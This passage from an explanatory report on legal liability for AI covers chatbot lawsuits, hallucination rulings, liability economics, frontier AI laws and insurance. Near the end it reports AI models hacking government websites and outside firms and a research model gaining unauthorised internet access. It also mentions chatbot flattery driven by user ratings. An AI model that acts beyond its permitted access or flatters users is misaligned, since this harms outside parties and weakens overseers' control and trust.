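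None of these tests measured injuries. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been at risk without a chatbot, and some may have been helped by one. To estimate the effect of a change, a researcher would need to follow comparable users with and without the change, and only the companies have the records. Character.AI does not appear to have published any outcomes for the teenagers it excluded. Lawyers for the families told Fortune that suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent could itself harm them, as Nolan reports.

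### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The timing of the companies' announcements suggests that the lawsuits had some influence. Character.AI twice announced protections within days of a suit, and OpenAI published its plans for cases like *Raine* on the day the family sued. New controls take more than a day to design and test, so the work must have begun earlier. The suits probably determined when the companies finished and announced the work, and perhaps how much of it they did.

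The timing of the product changes does not separate the effect of lawsuits from that of other pressures. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on 16 September 2025, the same day Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee and five days after the FTC demanded information from seven chatbot companies. When Character.AI shut out minors, its explanation mentioned regulators and the press but not the courts. This is only weak evidence that lawsuits did not influence the decision, since a company being sued has reason not to credit the lawsuit.

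Comparing companies suggests that publicity alone can produce quick changes. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. Within about two weeks Meta said it was training them not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, although none of these families had sued it. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering update in April 2025 without facing a comparable suit. The larger steps, such as excluding minors, came from a company that faced several suits, an unfavourable order and a federal inquiry at once.

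Conway's order led to no obvious change in the following weeks. According to Futurism, Character.AI responded by pointing to safety updates it had issued since Garcia sued. The company excluded minors five months after the order and settled eight months after it. The order probably made both more likely by showing that the company could not count on an early dismissal, but two or three companies are too few to confirm that.

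Medical device makers delayed new products while patients were suing them, for fear that a redesign would look like an admission that the old design was defective. OpenAI ran the same risk, because California courts allow evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, but it kept changing ChatGPT. Software updates are cheap and frequent, and leaving the chatbot unchanged would have led to more victims and more lawsuits.

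Chatbots also test the tolerance argument. Wide use brought in money and a great deal of data, and OpenAI said it learned from this use that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. But it could have simulated long conversations before release. Google's researchers had warned by 2021 that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, so part of the danger was known before millions of people used one. Data from use can also make a product worse. OpenAI traced its chatbot's flattery in April 2025 partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

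### Two rulings on false statements

Chatbots also invent facts, an error known as hallucination, and some of these false claims damage people's reputations. A Georgia court and a German court have treated such errors very differently.

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl checked, found the error and never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI and lost on 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's order.

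The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI for three separate reasons. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had said it could not open the document and OpenAI warned users about mistakes. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and to warn people about them. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no losses. Under the second reason, a company's investment in accuracy counts somewhat in its favor. The first is the easiest to satisfy, because a warning costs almost nothing.

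In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users could check for themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier welcomes the ruling, arguing that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so excusing AI errors would reward companies for replacing writers with software. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in 2024, when it made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised.

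In a hypothetical case, a chatbot makes 1,000 false statements a year, each causing $20,000 in reputational damage, for a total of $20 million. A prominent warning costs $100,000, while better training costs $5 million and halves the errors. If the warning removes liability, the company posts it and has no legal reason to pay for the training. If warnings don't reduce liability and every victim recovers damages, the training saves the company $10 million in damages, so it has good reason to pay for it.

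But the company could avoid the full $20 million by no longer answering questions about named people. If that lost it $4 million in revenue, it would still be cheaper than training and then paying for the remaining errors. Late in 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off rather than print certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because it falsely said he had been to prison. Strict liability, or at least the threat of it, protected him without making the model more accurate.

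The scale of the problem is easy to exaggerate. Schneier's estimate of 16,000 wrong summaries a second assumes that every search produces a summary. It applies an error rate of about 10%, from tests earlier in the year, to more than 5 trillion annual searches. If one search in five produced a summary, the figure would be about 3,200, and most of those errors would harm nobody. But a few serious errors can be costly. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely called him a sex offender.

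Neither ruling settles the law more broadly, because a Georgia trial court doesn't bind other courts and the Munich decision may be overturned on appeal. The cases also differed in how likely readers were to catch errors, since Riehl was a journalist who checked what he read, while most people who see a search summary probably don't.

### Should the user or the maker pay?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, build a model around this difference. An expert, such as a doctor, must choose between a safe course and a risky one. The risky course harms a client by an amount *H* if conditions are bad, which happens with probability *q*. An AI system advises on which to choose. With probability *ρ* its information is sound and its advice correct, and otherwise the advice is a coin toss. An expert who follows it without checking therefore causes an expected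 harm of

*q* × (1 − *ρ*)/2 × *H*.

The expert can pay to check the advice, though the check sometimes misses an error. The maker can pay to raise *ρ*, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent. The results depend on this last assumption. A maker that bears no liability gains nothing from extra accuracy, because customers cannot recognise it and so will not pay more for it. An expert who bears no liability has less reason to check.

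In this example, which uses invented figures, *q* is 20% and *H* is $100,000. Checking costs $300 a question and catches 80% of the errors. The maker can halve the AI's error rate for $100 a question when the AI is often wrong, and for $50 when it is already good. The example ignores what the expert loses by taking the safe course unnecessarily, and assumes that nobody checks when somebody else pays.

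| AI's advice is wrong | Cost per question if the user pays | Cost per question if the maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | $700 (user checks, AI stays the same) | $1,100 (AI improves, nobody checks) |
| 1% of the time | $200 (nobody checks, AI stays the same) | $150 (AI improves, nobody checks) |

In both rows, the system is more accurate when the maker is liable. But if the system is poor, decisions are more accurate when the user is liable, because a careful user catches more errors than the maker removes. De Chiara and colleagues similarly conclude that user liability is better only when checking is essential, and that the case for maker liability gets stronger as the technology improves.

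They also find that a better system can do harm if it leads people to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile, and that the maker may spend less on avoiding mistakes when users become better at catching them.

The model is theoretical, and it describes professionals. A lonely teenager can't realistically verify what a companion chatbot says, and Walters could not check a conversation he was not part of. Holding the company liable in such cases would not reduce anyone's checking, so the argument for user liability mostly disappears. That argument is much stronger when a lawyer files a brief containing invented precedents.

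The result would change if buyers could see how accurate a chatbot is. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier showing that making users liable is enough when users can pay for the harm they cause and can observe how much the maker invested in safety. Independent published error rates would bring AI closer to meeting the second condition, giving makers a commercial reason to improve even under a ruling like *Walters*. A company can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, and under De Chiara and colleagues' model, such a promise should give the company itself a reason to prevent infringement.

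De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the maker pays only if the user checked the advice. This keeps both parties careful, but a court would need proof that the user checked. Chat records show what a user asked and what the AI answered, but they seldom show whether the user then opened the source.

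## Frontier AI: state laws, European liability rules and insurers

Apart from the chatbot suits, few court cases have yet involved the makers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have had to judge their legal risk mainly from new state laws, a European directive, bills in Congress and the terms insurers offer.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight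 companies. It says no current model reaches the computing threshold, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside analysts who found a few that did, including models from OpenAI and xAI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers of that size to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, which AI Frontiers described in June 2025, allowed $10 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

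A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer required to publish a framework, so it would not by itself justify an expensive safety programme. The frameworks could matter more in court, where a company that broke its own published rules would probably look careless. Developers therefore have a reason to make those rules vague. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

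Illinois's audits could supply some of that verification, depending on what the auditors examine. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its own framework is easier to pass if the framework is vague. Auditors could also test the model directly, but *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish what the new rules require companies to show.

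### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, which the state laws leave to the courts. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A maker is strictly liable for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, and member states may no longer cap the total. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The maker is also liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

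The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. An injured person may therefore be able to sue the supplier of a base model as well as the firm that built an app on it.

Under the directive, a company escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, a developer gains nothing by choosing not to test. This avoids part of the problem in Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, damaged reputations or discrimination. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might win damages under the directive, but the hospital could not recover its lost income.

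The EU dropped the AI Liability Directive, a companion law that would have helped with some of those claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. The Commission announced the withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal removed no existing duty, since the proposal had never taken effect. But someone who loses money because a company was careless with an AI system must still prove under national law that the carelessness caused the loss.

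### Federal preemption and the liability bills

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Justice Department has since supported xAI's challenge to the Colorado AI Act. Some developers also want federal law to override state rules. Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta called for this and opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups, warning that a patchwork of state rules would hinder innovation. The lobbying suggests that Meta expected state laws to be costly, but it doesn't show how much Meta expected them to cost.

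Several proposals in Congress would add new duties, and some of them would remove state ones in exchange.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do or pay | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Pay for harm from defective design or missing warnings | Adds a federal right to sue |
| House draft, June 2026 | Undergo audits twice a year | Suspends state laws on AI development for three years |
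| Senate draft, September 2026 | Take reasonable care and prove it on request, or risk a blocked release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Pay for reckless design, with possible criminal penalties for hacking | Adds federal liability |

The House draft shows why preemption is hard to classify as permissive or restrictive. It would freeze state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which could displace Illinois's audits before they begin. But it would also require audits twice as often as Illinois does, and these would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

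Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators' draft combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A blocked release would cost a leading developer far more than any state fine.

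The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue its developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a company using the system might have to pay in place of an insolvent developer, and could then try to recover the money. Businesses would therefore have a reason to check a supplier's finances and safety record before buying. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), however, predicts that the bill would set American AI back.

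The Hawley–Murphy bill followed disclosures by AI companies that their models had hacked government websites and outside firms. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that never looked for the risk could be harder to sue under the bill. Under state negligence law, by contrast, a court can find it careless not to look. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill's introduction. At a Senate hearing the day before that report, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

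That same week, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, including controls and audits. President Trump called the document "morally binding", but breaking it does not in itself make a company liable for damages.

### What the developers did

Companies have responded to the laws most visibly by publishing documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. According to the website TensorFeed, in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a document written for the law, and OpenAI published its statutory framework in May 2026. Both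 companies kept separate voluntary policies.

The timing and stated purpose of Anthropic's new document make it fairly clear that SB 53 prompted it. Whether the law prompted new safety work is much less clear, because the main developers already had frameworks. The law's text, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, says that they had adopted them voluntarily as an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed.

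A legal duty can still stop companies from abandoning a practice they began voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes in the third version of its voluntary policy, and *Silent Revision* (2026) examines unannounced changes that developers make to their frameworks. A company that weakens a document required by statute is accountable to a state attorney general.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws caused a developer to spend more on safety. The companies do not publish comparable figures for safety staff or budgets, and Illinois's audits have not started. The laws also took effect for all the large American developers at about the same time, just as the EU's AI Act was imposing similar duties, so researchers have almost no unaffected developers to compare them with. Firms with revenue just under $500 million might serve as a comparison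 group, but there are few of them and they build less capable models.

Developers have made quicker and more expensive changes in response to their own accidents. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

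OpenAI's eleven-day pause in frontier training probably cost it much more than SB 53's largest fine. No law required the pause, so it is evidence that developers will sometimes pay heavily for safety without a ruling against them. But OpenAI did face a legal threat. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. OpenAI would also have been easier to portray as reckless if it had kept training after a known failure.

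### Why a model's supplier may invest too little

Most businesses that use frontier AI pay a developer for access to its model and build their own products on it, which makes it harder to give the right firm a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this problem with one supplier and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money and reputation. In the paper's basic model, the supplier bears none of that loss directly.

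The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, may do further training on its own data, and competes for travellers. An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the supplier's training and *k* is the agency's own. Training cannot reduce *a*, while *b* sets the size of the accident costs that it can reduce. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's general training carries over to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly more training lowers the cost.

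The supplier profits from safety only because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Suppose ten agencies use the model and $1 million of extra training would save each of them $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the supplier has half the bargaining power, its fees rise by only $750,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off sharing the full cost, but each negotiates separately, after the supplier has decided whether to do the training.

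Tsoy's formulas imply that, under a flat subscription fee and while the agencies still do some of their own training, the supplier trains at φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, the supplier trains at a quarter of that level. Fees per unit of text processed lower the supplier's investment further, because they raise the cost of each sale and so reduce the agencies' sales.

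The chatbots may be no less safe as a result. In the model, agencies add their own training until more of it no longer pays, and they reach the same total however much the supplier did. The waste comes from ten agencies each paying for training that the supplier could have done once. Total safety falls short only if the agencies do no training and rely entirely on the supplier, which is probably common among small businesses. Competition, by contrast, tends to make the agencies train more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each one gains customers from its rivals when it cuts its accident costs.

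A required minimum for the supplier's training can correct its underinvestment. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum benefits the industry as long as the agencies still train their own versions. A very strict minimum could make the supplier leave the market.

### What happens when the supplier is liable

Tsoy then makes the supplier pay for some accidents as well. The amount of training depends on the product of two terms, which changes from

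(1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*

to

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ).

Here 1 stands for the highest price any customer would pay, and *w* is the cost of running the model. The supplier's new liability consists of *b*ₚ, which training can reduce, and *a*ₚ, which it cannot. A larger *b*ₚ makes safety training more valuable, while a larger *a*ₚ makes the business less profitable, so there are fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. The money DuPont spent defending itself against implant patients was a cost like *a*ₚ, since changing the polymer would not have reduced it.

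For example, suppose 1 − *a* − *w* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01 and β is 1. Liability with *b*ₚ of 0.005 and *a*ₚ of 0.02 raises the product from 0.005 to 0.0072, and safety training rises by 20%. If *a*ₚ is 0.2 instead, the product falls to 0.0045 and safety training falls by about 5%. Liability is therefore much more likely to make models safer if it covers harm that a developer can prevent than if it mostly pays for unavoidable accidents and legal defence.

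If a court only moves existing liability from the agencies to the supplier, the model predicts no change in safety, because the supplier passes the cost back through its fees. This holds only if the agencies can pay. If they would go bankrupt, holding the supplier liable adds a cost that nobody bore before. Rules that reach the supplier, like the new European directive, should therefore matter most when a rich developer sells to small firms.

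Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that all agencies are alike. The model covers frequent, fairly small accidents and excludes catastrophes, where the main problem becomes how much a company can pay.

### How insurance changes the calculation

A company with liability insurance pays a premium now instead of uncertain damages later. Whether it also becomes safer depends on what the insurer checks. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim, and a safeguard costing $400,000 a year would halve that chance. The insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout, and the company pays the first $5 million of any claim (the deductible).

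| Company's situation | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay the whole claim | $500,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10 million | $100,000 | No |
| Insured, at a premium that ignores safeguards | $50,000 | No |
| Insured, at a premium that reflects safeguards | $500,000 | Yes |

Insurance can thus make a wealthy firm more careless or a poorer firm more careful. But the judgment-proof firm with $10 million would not buy this policy by choice, because the premium without the safeguard would be $900,000 a year and the risk costs the firm only $200,000. A law or a large customer would have to require it.

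A firm may take less care once it is insured, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Besides varying the premium, an insurer can inspect a company, refuse cover until it adopts certain safeguards, or reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. Insurers have also paid for safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

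In many other cases, insurance has failed to improve safety. To win customers, insurers have set premiums too low, and they have helped policyholders avoid liability with box-ticking exercises or by hiding information. Most liability policies pay for the company's legal defence, so the insurer may find it cheaper to limit what plaintiffs can prove than to prevent the next accident. After data breaches, for example, lawyers have often told investigators to write down as little as possible, which also makes it harder for engineers to learn what went wrong. Insurance is more likely to improve safety if the insurer would pay most of a large loss itself.

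Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the product's customers, because customers have little reason to punish a company for those risks. Trout also thinks founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from wider use of AI insurance.

### Silent cover and new exclusions

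Most AI risk currently falls under ordinary insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude it, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent coverage. Like the third company in the table, a company with silent coverage saves almost nothing by making its system safer, because its premium doesn't reflect the AI risk.

Some insurers are now excluding AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. An uninsured company with enough money to pay its own claims has a full incentive to prevent them, but a small company has little more incentive than before, and its victims may recover nothing. Exclusions may also slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately held back AI projects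 because of possible errors.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They usually set premiums from past claims, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so old claims are a poor guide to new systems. Three suppliers also account for more than 80% of business use of AI models, and a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues suggest setting premiums from tests of each system's current performance, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. They also recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model's supplier for now. This exclusion would leave businesses that use the model with a risk they cannot fix and give insurers no reason to press the supplier to reduce it.

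### Liability for a catastrophe

The case for strong liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and that a rule written today may not cover future dangers. A developer facing strict liability has a reason to look for risks that no regulator has listed. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company might be liable even under existing negligence law if a computer worm escaped from its safety tests and damaged millions of machines. Courts could also make liability strict by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, but they rarely add activities to that category. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful.

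The usual reply is that even a large developer would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages from a catastrophe. Suppose a careless design carries a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer worth $500 billion would count only half of that, and one worth $5 billion would count only $500,000. Liability still gives very large companies some reason to be careful because they have much to lose, but it leaves out a growing share of the harm as the possible catastrophe gets bigger. The people running the company may also discount a disaster that has never happened. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses, and victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model.

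The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the missing amount earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the $500 billion developer's design also has a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident, a court would have to add $5 billion to the award for that accident to make up for the $50 million a year that the developer ignores. This would give the company a reason to prevent the catastrophe. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never occurred, and the punitive award in this example would be 50 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional.

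Trout instead proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm only, sold by one specialised insurer that the main developers would preferably own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety, and none could insure itself through a company that it alone controlled. Under a related scheme, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and promise to share the cost of a serious accident at any reactor. This provides about $16 billion in total, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount. Because an AI catastrophe could cost much more, Van der Merwe and colleagues would add safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. They would generally let injured people sue even if a company had followed those rules.
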